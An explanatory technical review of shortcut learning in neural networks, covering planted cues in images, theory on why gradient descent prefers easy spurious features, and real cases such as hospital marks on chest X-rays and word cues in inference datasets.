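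This result is stronger than the pixel results in one respect, because the shortcut lowered accuracy by about five percentage points even on examples from the same source as the training data. Shah and colleagues tried many settings for the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and none removed the problem. However, the data are artificial, and core features in real data rarely consist of seven alternating bands.

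### An easy picture on top of a hard one

Simplicity is harder to control in photographs, so Shah and colleagues also made images by stacking two pictures, one above the other. In one class, a handwritten 0 from MNIST always appeared above a car from CIFAR-10, and in the other, a 1 appeared above a truck. A classifier could use either half to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, one of the four convolutional networks they tried, reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

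All four networks reached 100% accuracy on the stacked pictures by using only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their answers or visibly affect their confidence, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks therefore labeled a truck under a 0 as a car, with no visible drop in confidence to show that the two halves disagreed.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the test with all ten digits, each paired in training with one CIFAR-10 class. The network relied mainly on the digits. Training it for longer did not improve its accuracy on randomly paired pictures, which suggests that it did not go on to learn the objects after learning the digits.

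In these experiments, one cue was easier by design. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, instead gave networks several equally predictive cues and looked at which one they used. In one dataset, a figure's colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then tested the networks on new combinations of these cues. For example, if small figures, blue figures and triangles had each belonged to a different class in training, the label a network gave to a small blue triangle would show which cue it followed.

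A fully connected network, ResNet20 and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, and this result was stable over ten random initialisations. The fully connected network and the transformer scored nearly 100% when colour defined the correct label and 33%, which is chance with three classes, when any other cue did. ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to some degree. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the main cue.

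With photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. No single cue dominated, and the three together did not fully account for how the networks classified the training combinations, which suggests that they also used something nobody had labelled. In practice, a network trained to estimate age may learn to use ethnicity if the two are correlated in its data. Scimeca and colleagues report that the preferred cues tend to be those with the shortest descriptions. This may explain the preference, but the length of a description always depends on the language used to write it.

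### How few examples are enough?

Suppose the corner pixel is red in 59,997 training pictures and blue in the other three, which all show dogs. The pixel is almost constant, but the three exceptions carry some information. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied cases like this in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* by adding a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class in three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 pictures. Some patterns were small, such as a square in the top-left corner, and others covered the whole picture with random noise.

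They then added the same pattern to the test pictures and calculated the spurious score, which is the share of pictures for which the pattern raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than a threshold. With ten classes, the threshold was 0.1.

For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of marked examples went from zero to three, in every dataset and for both target classes tested. In some cases a single example among 60,000 was enough. Accuracy dropped significantly on pictures with the pattern but hardly changed on ordinary test pictures, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

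The measure may overstate the effect, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.2 counts towards the spurious score but need not change the answer. The strongest pattern was also obvious, adding a random value of up to the full brightness range to every pixel. Small patterns generally had lower scores. These results show only that an almost constant corner pixel is less safe than a constant one. They do not establish how much harm three blue corners would do.

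Rare correlations can also leak private information. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier that was more likely to answer "Tony Blair" whenever the background was pink, because its training set had a picture of him against a pink background. Anyone who noticed this pattern could infer that the picture was in the training set.

### Predictivity and availability

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time rather than on 49 others that always did. How well a feature predicts the label therefore doesn't fully determine whether a network uses it. Hermann and colleagues distinguish predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, from availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input.

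In their artificial data, each example starts as two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The label is +1 or −1, and each number tends to have the same sign as the label. Predictivity is then

ρ = Pr(label = sign of z).

If each number has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, a predictivity of 0.9 requires class averages of +1.28 and −1.28, and 0.85 requires +1.04 and −1.04. The network never sees the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

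x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and the α's set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s adds no information about the label, since anyone who knew the directions could simply divide by α_s. It only makes the shortcut more prominent. The researchers also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of a random network before adding it to the input, which makes the feature harder to recover.

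A good classifier should make some use of both features, so some reliance on z_s is appropriate. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on z_s relative to z_c, minus the best classifier's. For example, if the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the core feature has 0.9, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

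When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 against 0.9 for the other feature but was amplified 64 times as much (α_s = 64α_c), and deeper networks were more biased toward it. Networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear ones.

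The same trade-off appeared in simple pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape represented one feature. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the animal does, so this effect of size may partly explain why networks learn to use grass to recognise cows.

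A cue's availability also depends on the learner. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed Gabor filters, which respond to edges and bars much as cells in the early visual cortex do. The network then relied far less on the single pixel, because the filters suppress fine detail, though a larger cue would still pass through them. But accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 also fell, from about 95% to about 70%, partly because the pictures had to be in greyscale.

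People notice some features more readily than others. In experiments with unfamiliar objects, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) found in *Feature blindness* that people concentrated on shape and overlooked other features that predicted the category better. They also tended to learn only one of several predictive features. People, like networks, can therefore settle on one easily learned feature and ignore the rest, although a single pixel is not easy for a person to pick up on.

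### Predicting the winner from one number per feature

The experiments with planted cues in images date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks that are small by current standards. In 2026, experimenters ran similar tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model. They chose 37 yes-or-no features of a text, such as whether it is in Spanish or contains code. For each pair of features, they trained the model to separate texts with both features from texts with neither, then tested it on texts with only one. After learning to separate Spanish code from English prose, for example, the model classified Spanish prose and English code by language.

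The experimenters assigned each feature a numerical strength. They fitted the strengths so that the difference between any two matches, as closely as possible, the log-odds that the trained model follows one feature over the other. Chess ratings work the same way, with one number per player and an expected result that depends on the difference. If one number per feature is enough, strengths fitted on all pairs but one should predict the outcome for the remaining pair.

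The predicted feature won in 92.4% of feature pairs when the experimenters fine-tuned the whole model, and in 96.5% when they trained only a linear probe on its activations. If feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in more than 98% of cases with either method. The order of the features was similar in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.98 for probes and between 0.82 and 0.92 for fine-tuning.

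The formula for a feature and its XOR applies to any two features that always go together in a probe's training data. If language shifts the average activations by a distance s and code shifts them by a distance t, the probe's output on Spanish prose is roughly proportional to s² − t². The probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations further, so one number per feature is nearly enough to predict which one it will follow.

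The ranking from fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63 with the ranking from the probes, and fine-tuning gave much more weight to small planted marks, such as one random string of characters. Sometimes the result also depended on the direction of the correlation. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Assigning each feature a fixed strength can't explain both results. When two features were roughly equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave almost every text the same label.

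Language and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on examples that also differ in some other way will therefore probably detect that difference instead. In a 27-billion-parameter model, harmful advice became stronger relative to other features, while lying and flattery gained less.

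Counterexamples reduced reliance on the stronger feature, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training data. When the experimenters added all of one missing combination, such as English code labelled "code", the model classified the fourth combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more but barely affected a probe.

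AI agents wrote and ran most of the code for these experiments, and the experimenters did not review it in detail. The experimenters put the chance that their overall story is correct at about 80%, and think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

### Where the experiments disagree

A network learns a single-pixel cue because it can read the pixel almost directly, whereas recognising an aeroplane takes many steps. Experiments suggest that networks don't simply choose the sparsest hypothesis, which would mean preferring a cue of one pixel to a cue of many. Wu and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy was 15.6% with one altered pixel per picture and 9.7% with three. Yang and colleagues found spread-out patterns easier to learn than small ones, and Hermann and colleagues found larger shapes easier to learn than smaller ones.

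Results also conflict on whether predictivity or availability matters more. When convolutional networks learned the unfamiliar objects that people found hard, they always used the most predictive feature, while the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored 49 features that were more predictive than the one they used. The trade-off between predictivity and availability can explain both results, provided that the features of the unfamiliar objects were all fairly easy for a network to extract. But nobody can predict how much availability makes up for a given loss of predictivity in a new dataset. In the language experiments, for example, the strengths come from contests that had already been run.

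Some networks rely on a shortcut only partly. ResNet20 used several cues at once, ResNet-101 kept some ability to recognise objects without the pixel, and the Waterbirds network classified 60% of its worst group correctly. Shah and colleagues call the preference for simple features extreme because their networks ignored the harder features altogether. Total reliance seems to require a cue that predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly and is much easier to learn than the alternative.

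Results on weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, conflict. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the effect of rare patterns, while Malhotra and colleagues found that it made the problem worse when most training pictures had the cue pixel. Both findings may be right, because weight decay penalises large weights. A pattern that helps with only three pictures out of 60,000 may not reduce the training error enough to offset that penalty. A pixel that predicts the label in nine pictures out of ten reduces the error far more, and relying on it may even need smaller weights than recognising the objects would.

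## Why does gradient descent prefer the easy cue even when the intended concept fits perfectly?

Gradient descent learns an easy cue early because the cue reduces the loss on most pictures. Once the network classifies those pictures confidently, they have little effect on its weights, and only the exceptions still push it strongly towards the core feature. Researchers have proved versions of this account for small networks and have also found a second cause, which would remain even if training went on forever.

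Many earlier explanations assumed some obstacle to learning the intended concept: the core feature was too noisy to predict every label, or it was harder to compute than the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use a cue when there is no such obstacle. They studied tasks that meet five conditions:

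- The core feature alone predicts every label.
- Its distribution stays the same after training.
- Among pictures with the same label, the cue is independent of the core feature.
- The cue takes only two values in training.
- The classifier receives the cue and the core feature as separate inputs.

### A case where the best classifier ignores the cue

Let the core feature be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let the cue be +1 for a blue pixel and −1 for a red one. A linear classifier computes

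score = w₁ · core + w₂ · cue

and answers "dog" if the score is positive. The boundary is where the score is 0. Doubling both weights doubles every score but leaves the boundary in place, so we can fix the scale by requiring label × score to be at least 1 for every training picture, with +1 as the label for dogs and −1 for cats. If the nearest picture reaches exactly 1, its distance from the boundary (the margin) is 1/√(w₁² + w₂²). The max-margin classifier is therefore the one with the smallest weights that meet the requirement. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses approaches this classifier, given unlimited time.

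With the 95% cue, pictures that follow the correlation require w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the exceptions require w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the cue no weight, and would do the same if the cue held for 99.99% of the pictures, because one exception imposes the same requirement as a thousand. If the cue is perfect, there are no exceptions, so the second requirement disappears. The smallest weights are then ½ and ½, and a later picture with the wrong colour gets a score of 0.

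This dataset has the same four groups as Waterbirds, but the max-margin classifier doesn't take the shortcut that real networks take. Nagarajan and colleagues found two things missing from the explanation, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Some pictures of dogs are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the core feature is 1 for a hard picture of a dog and 4 for an easy one, with −1 and −4 for cats, and the cue is prominent, coded ±2. In the training set, the cue is right in every hard picture and wrong only in some easy ones. The requirements are now w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.3.

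| Picture | Core × label | Cue × label | Label × score, core only (1, 0) | Label × score, max-margin (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: hard, cue right | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: easy, cue wrong | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Later: hard, cue wrong | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Using the cue doubles the margin from 1 to 2, because it moves the hard pictures away from the boundary, and the easy exceptions it moves closer were far enough away to allow this. The classifier gets every training picture right but misclassifies a hard picture with the wrong cue, even though the core feature alone would have been enough to classify it correctly.

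This can happen even when the exceptions aren't an easier kind of picture. If 95% of 1,000 pictures follow the correlation, the hardest picture is nineteen times as likely to follow it as to be an exception. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using linear classifiers on randomly generated features. The more pictures they included, the larger the weights a max-margin classifier needed. They did not prove that this must happen, but suspected that it does because larger samples contain rarer and harder pictures.

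Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions with the core feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole training set that way. In the example r is 0.25. For a cue coded ±1, and leaving out some terms that are small when the core feature alone needs large weights, their theorem says that

1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1.

When the exceptions are few and easy, r is close to 0 and the cue's weight must be close to 1 or higher. Reversing the cue then lowers a score of 1 by 2, which makes a right answer wrong. When the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is close to 1 and the upper bound keeps the weight close to 0. The bounds are loose for values of r in between. At r = 0.25, for example, the lower bound is 0.

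The researchers also tested a linear max-margin classifier that predicted obesity from a table of people's habits and body measurements. On the original data, the classifier hardly used the public transport column and classified the whole test set correctly. They then selected 591 training examples in which this column matched the label in all but 10. After training on these, the classifier was 99.5% accurate on test examples in which the column matched the label and 57.2% accurate on the rest.

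### Coloured lines and tinted pets

Nagarajan and colleagues tested a deep network on CIFAR-10 photographs with lines drawn through them. Each photograph had a vertical line through the middle of each of its three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first channel. Each line could be lighter or darker, which gives 16 patterns, and they assigned one pattern to each of the ten classes. Half of the training photographs had the pattern for their class, and the other half had one of the other nine at random. A ResNet trained on these photographs lost about 10% or more of its accuracy when the correlation between pattern and class changed.

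They attribute the loss to geometric skew, but the argument is less exact for a deep network, which has no simple equivalent of the linear margin. They instead measured how far the network's weights moved from their starting values as it learned to fit the data. This distance generally grew with the number of pictures, although it levelled off when they lowered the learning rate during training.

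Another of their experiments used photographs of cats and dogs in which colour had no correlation with the animal. They stored each photograph in the blue and green channels only. Most photographs were bluish, with 95% of the brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green. About 20 of the 18,000 training photographs were greenish, with the proportions reversed. When all the test photographs were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training photographs were greenish.

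Their explanation comes close to the rule "cat XOR pixel colour". Adding the blue and green channels gives the original picture whatever the tint. Subtracting green from blue gives the picture at 90% strength if the photograph is bluish, and its negative at the same strength if it is greenish. A linear rule that recognises dogs from the difference is therefore right on bluish photographs and reversed on greenish ones. The sum and the difference both work on nearly all the training data, and a classifier that maximises its margin uses both.

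The researchers' argument is informal, and they did not check whether the network used the difference. If it did, the near-constant tint was much more dangerous than a constant corner pixel, because it affected the whole picture and supplied the XOR almost already computed.

Many weak cues can also add up to a strong one. In one experiment, a network trained on MNIST digits with a second channel in which each pixel independently indicated the label with only 55% or 60% reliability. Added together, the pixels predict nearly every label. Reversing all of them in the test set reduced accuracy to 0%.

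### Statistical skew

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, because its exceptions are exactly as hard as the other pictures. The max-margin classifier ignores the cue on this dataset, but gradient descent approaches that classifier so slowly that real training stops far short of it.

Let q be the share of training pictures in which the cue agrees with the label. At the start, every picture has the same influence. The average push on w₁ is 1, since the core feature always agrees with the label, and the average push on w₂ is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is 0.9 for the 95% cue, so the classifier learns the cue almost as fast as the core feature.

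With the exponential loss, e^(−label × score), and very small steps, one can solve the whole course of training. If both weights start at 0, then after time t

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2qt) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − q)t).

For q = 0.95 this gives:

| Training time | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue | Cue weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
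| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The cue's weight never falls. It levels off at ½ · ln(q/(1 − q)) ≈ 1.47, where the larger loss on each exception exactly offsets the smaller number of exceptions. The core weight keeps growing, which gradually makes the cue unimportant, but it grows only logarithmically because the loss and its gradient are by then tiny. The ratio of the cue's weight to the core weight would not reach 1% until about t = 10⁶⁴.

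The classifier gets all four kinds of training picture right throughout, since w₁ is always larger than w₂. But it can fail on later pictures in which the core feature is weaker, such as a dog half hidden behind a fence. If the core feature is 0.3 instead of 1, the classifier follows a contradictory cue at t = 100 but not at t = 1,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that for any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, the cue's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

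To isolate this effect in neural networks, they duplicated training images, which changes how often gradient descent uses each image but does not move the max-margin boundary. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and made ten copies of each, each with a different pattern of lines, so that the pattern carried no information about the class. They then duplicated the copies whose pattern matched their class until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. A ResNet trained on the enlarged set relied more on the lines than one trained on the balanced set, and a fully connected network gave a similar result on MNIST. Even the ResNet trained on the balanced set was somewhat sensitive to the lines, so the two skews probably do not explain all of this sensitivity.

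### When the cue is also simpler: a theorem about XOR

In those tasks a linear rule on the core feature was enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that SGD prioritizes the cue when the intended concept is harder than the cue. The intended concept in this paper is XOR, which was the unwanted rule in the "cat XOR pixel colour" example.

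Each input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two bits differ and −1 when they are the same. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label. The third bit, x₃, is the cue, and it equals y with probability 1 − λ. A smaller λ means a stronger correlation, and the 95% cue corresponds to λ = 0.05. The other d − 3 bits are random noise.

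The network has one layer of p ReLU neurons and an output:

f(x) = (1/p) · Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x).

Each neuron starts with a random weight vector wⱼ of length θ and an output weight aⱼ of θ or −θ. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once, using the logistic loss and a fresh batch of m examples at each step. Since no example repeats, the network can't memorise the exceptions.

It can easily represent either rule. Two neurons are enough for the cue, because max(0, x₃) − max(0, −x₃) = x₃. Four are enough for the XOR:

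½ · [max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)].

The theorem describes what happens as d grows. In its conditions, C is a large constant and "≪" means that the left side becomes negligible compared with the right:

- The exceptions become rare: λ ≪ 1/log d.
- The number of neurons satisfies log⁵ d ≪ p ≪ d^C.
- The starting weights are small: d^(−C/2) ≪ θ ≪ 1/log^(5C) d.
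- The learning rate η satisfies log(d)/d^C ≪ η ≪ 1/log³ d.
- The batches are large: m ≫ d · log⁶(d)/θ².

Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network reaches a majority accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) and a minority accuracy of at most d^(−C). As d grows, the two accuracies tend to 100% and 0%. The number of steps is of order log(d)/η when θ shrinks like a power of 1/d, and smaller by a factor of log log d when θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d.

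Margalit Glasgow had shown that, when there is no cue, a network of this type learns the XOR from about d times a power of log d examples. In the new theorem, when θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d, the network trains on about that many examples, up to logarithmic factors, but learns only the cue. With smaller starting weights, it trains on far more data and still learns only the cue, which LaBonte and Muthukumar attribute to slower learning of the XOR from such a start. The theorem describes the network at that point in training and does not rule out that it learns the XOR later.

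### The phases of training

LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrate the proof with a run that uses d = 100, λ = 0.1, ten neurons, a learning rate of 0.05, starting weights of length 0.01 and 5,000 new examples per step. Read literally, the theorem's conditions would require more than 2,000 neurons and billions of examples per step, so the run illustrates the phases outside the range the proof covers.

In **Phase Ia**, the sign of each neuron's cue weight comes to match the sign of a. At first the outputs are close to 0 and every example counts equally. The average product of cue and label is 1 − 2λ, and a neuron is active on about half of the examples, so each step changes its cue weight by about η · a · (½ − λ). In the illustrated run that is 0.4 · η · a.

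The push towards the XOR is weaker because it comes only from inputs on which the other bits nearly cancel, so x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active. For a typical neuron with 100 bits, about 11% of inputs meet this condition, and the push is about 0.04 · η · a. This is ten times weaker than the push towards the easy cue, and the ratio grows like √d.

A neuron contributes to the shortcut when its cue weight and output weight have the same sign. If the signs differ, gradient descent pushes the cue weight through zero, which should take only about five steps for a typical neuron in this run.

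**Phase Ib: the cue grows exponentially.** The larger the cue weight or the output weight, the faster the other grows. The XOR weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, and nothing suppresses them yet, but the cue has a head start of about √d. After a time of order (log log d)/η, the network's prediction on a typical input is x₃.

**Phase II: the cue suppresses the XOR.** This phase takes up most of the training. Let γ be the average size of the network's score, and let ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) be the probability it then assigns to the answer that the cue indicates. Each step changes a neuron's cue weight by roughly

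η · (cue weight) · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)).

Growth is exponential at first, when ψ is ½. It slows as the network becomes more confident, and would stop when the confidence reached 1 − λ, the reliability of the cue. Meanwhile, the majority examples have a small loss, so they hardly affect the weights. The push towards the XOR shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ).

The condition on λ is needed only in this phase. By the end of the phase, γ is about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. If λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the cue weight is still growing when the phase ends, and the suppression never weakens.

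In the illustrated run, the cue weights grow exponentially, overtake all the others, and then rise only slowly. The XOR weights remain very small.

### If the exceptions stay common

LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for the case where λ stays fixed as d grows, for example at 5%. They argue that the cue weight would eventually overshoot the point where its growth stops and then shrink, leaving room for the XOR. In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough λ, several neurons began to learn the XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although other neurons still relied on the cue.

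They also analyse a simplified model of one neuron, in which the cue's margin settles at γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ) and the weight for the XOR then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. The table gives the results of their formula for a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial XOR weight of 0.001, about the starting value in the run above.

| λ | Cue's margin γ* | XOR growth rate | Steps until the XOR overtakes the cue |
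|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

On this account, rare exceptions delay the intended concept but don't prevent it. The model is too simple to trust in detail. Because it ties the neuron's output weight to its cue weight, it predicts that the XOR grows more slowly at λ = 0.4 than at λ = 0.1, even though the cue is much weaker at λ = 0.4. This prediction is probably an artefact.

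### Gradient starvation

When one feature has already reduced the loss on most examples, little gradient remains for learning another. Researchers call this general mechanism gradient starvation. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives a simple formula for the size of the effect.

Suppose part of a network has learned the cue and predicts the label with confidence q, which is exactly how often the cue is right. The rest of the network still outputs about 0. Under the logistic loss, an example's influence is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. That is 1 − q for a majority example and q for an exception. Averaged over the data, the influence is

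q · (1 − q) + (1 − q) · q = 2q(1 − q),

compared with ½ in an untrained network. The gradient for the core feature therefore falls to 4q(1 − q) of what it would be without the correlation.

| Share of examples in which the cue is right | Influence of a majority example | Influence of an exception | Core gradient remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
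| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4% |

With the 95% cue, half of the remaining push towards the core feature comes from the 5% of examples that are exceptions. A perfect cue has no exceptions, and the push fades as the network becomes more confident. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model equals 2q(1 − q), since λ = 1 − q.

Qiu and colleagues tested how the relative difficulty of the two features affects learning. In some of their data, both features were parities, which are products of several ±1 bits. The cue might have four bits, for example, and the core feature ten. At the start of training, each extra bit in a parity weakens its gradient by a factor of about the square root of the input's length, the same factor by which the gradient for x₁x₂ is weaker than the gradient for x₃. A two-layer network with 100 neurons learned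 the core feature more slowly when the cue was simpler or more reliable. Even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The cue's reliability made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the training time rose steeply.

Qiu and colleagues' network eventually learned the core feature and fitted it perfectly, even when the cue was right 99% of the time. This doesn't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero and that training stops after a set number of steps. Qiu and colleagues kept that share fixed and trained for longer.

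### Separate groups of neurons

In these experiments, almost all the neurons that had learned the cue continued to use it, while others gradually learned the core feature. A lemma by Qiu and colleagues suggests why the neurons that learned the cue do not switch. If a neuron's cue weights are large enough, the cue alone determines whether the neuron is active, and the neuron gets no gradient for the core feature. In a very small network, too few neurons may remain to learn the core feature at all.

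LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations with a fixed λ. It is harder to tell what a neuron responds to in image networks, so Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer separately for each feature and found that few neurons had large weights for both. This helps explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut.

The cue also persists after the network has learned the core feature. If the core feature contributes a margin of c to the score and the cue contributes s, the average loss is proportional to

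q · ln(1 + e^(−(c + s))) + (1 − q) · ln(1 + e^(−(c − s))).

For q = 0.95, the best value of s is 2.94 when c is 0. As c grows, the best value falls towards 1.47, the same limit as in the four-point dataset. Its size relative to c tends to 0, but the value itself does not, contrary to what Qiu and colleagues write. When the cue was right only about 60% of the time, the networks gradually forgot it.

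A network sometimes learns parts of the easy cue and the intended concept together, instead of learning the cue first. This happened with "staircase" functions, which the network learns one term at a time. Methods such as Just Train Twice, which use an early version of the network to find examples where the cue points to the wrong label, then had trouble finding them.

### From two layers to deep networks

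In all these accounts, a cue's early advantage comes from its direct correlation with the label, and the examples it explains then contribute less to learning the core feature. Geometric skew differs because it would make a linear classifier use the cue even after unlimited training. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, even in their simplest tasks. For example, a method that corrects for how often the network sees each group would not make the exceptions harder to fit.

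The XOR theorem applies to two-layer networks trained on bit strings with one cue and one core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that extending it to even three layers would be nontrivial. Qiu and colleagues report that networks with more layers behaved similarly on their bit strings, and that image datasets such as Waterbirds produced similar learning curves. So the order of learning probably carries over to deep networks, but the rates and thresholds may not. For instance, the Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 60%, while the theorem gives 0% in the limit.

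Training on fresh examples at every step also differs from ordinary training, and it may make the long-run results look too favourable. When the data are always new, the exceptions keep producing a large loss until the network learns the core feature. If the training set is fixed, a large network can memorise the exceptions instead, and the push towards the core feature then fades too. That may be why the networks of Shah and colleagues, which trained on a fixed set, never learned the harder features.

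## How much do real image and language models rely on shortcuts?

Real models often rely on spurious cues that nobody deliberately put in their training data, though seldom on those cues alone. Removing such a cue, or making it point to the wrong answer, can make a model lose from a few percentage points of accuracy to more than half of its correct answers. The largest losses mostly come from tests designed to find a model's worst cases. Nobody knows how common shortcuts are among all models, because researchers mainly publish the ones they find.

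### Hospitals, copyright tags and textures

Several of the best-known cases come from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measures how well pneumonia detectors trained on X-rays from some hospitals work at others, using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. X-rays can carry marks that differ between hospitals, and because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, these marks help predict the diagnosis. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that relied on such marks instead of on the lungs.

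Knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from can help predict pneumonia. Suppose half the X-rays come from a hospital where 30% show pneumonia, and half from one where 1% do. A rule that uses only the hospital would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 78% of the time, counting ties as half, but it couldn't distinguish between patients from the same hospital.

Researchers built many similar detectors during the COVID-19 pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, so they seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals. They blame how the training data was collected, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If the positive X-rays come from one source and the negative ones from another,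 any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out a shortcut, because that data may contain the same cue.

Only some COVID-19 datasets had this problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a cue such as sharpness or contrast separates positive from negative X-rays. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

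Outside medicine, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real counterpart of the corner pixel, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The more popular story of a military network that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of spotting tanks can't count as evidence here, because people usually tell it without naming a dataset, a network or an error rate.

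Texture is a less clear-cut case because it may be an unreliable core feature instead of a spurious one. Fur is part of a cat in a way that a hospital's mark is not part of pneumonia. Geirhos and others reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than like another cat's. According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, relying on texture also makes networks worse at recognising distorted pictures.

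### Word cues in pairs of sentences

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and co-authors described word cues in datasets for this task. Paid workers wrote many of the sentences, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to add "not" or "never". A classifier that sees only the second sentence cannot judge how the two are related, but it still scores well above one that always gives the most common answer.

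In 2019 McCoy and co-authors built a test called HANS around another cue, the number of words the two sentences share. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" use the same words, but neither implies the other. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets such pairs wrong.

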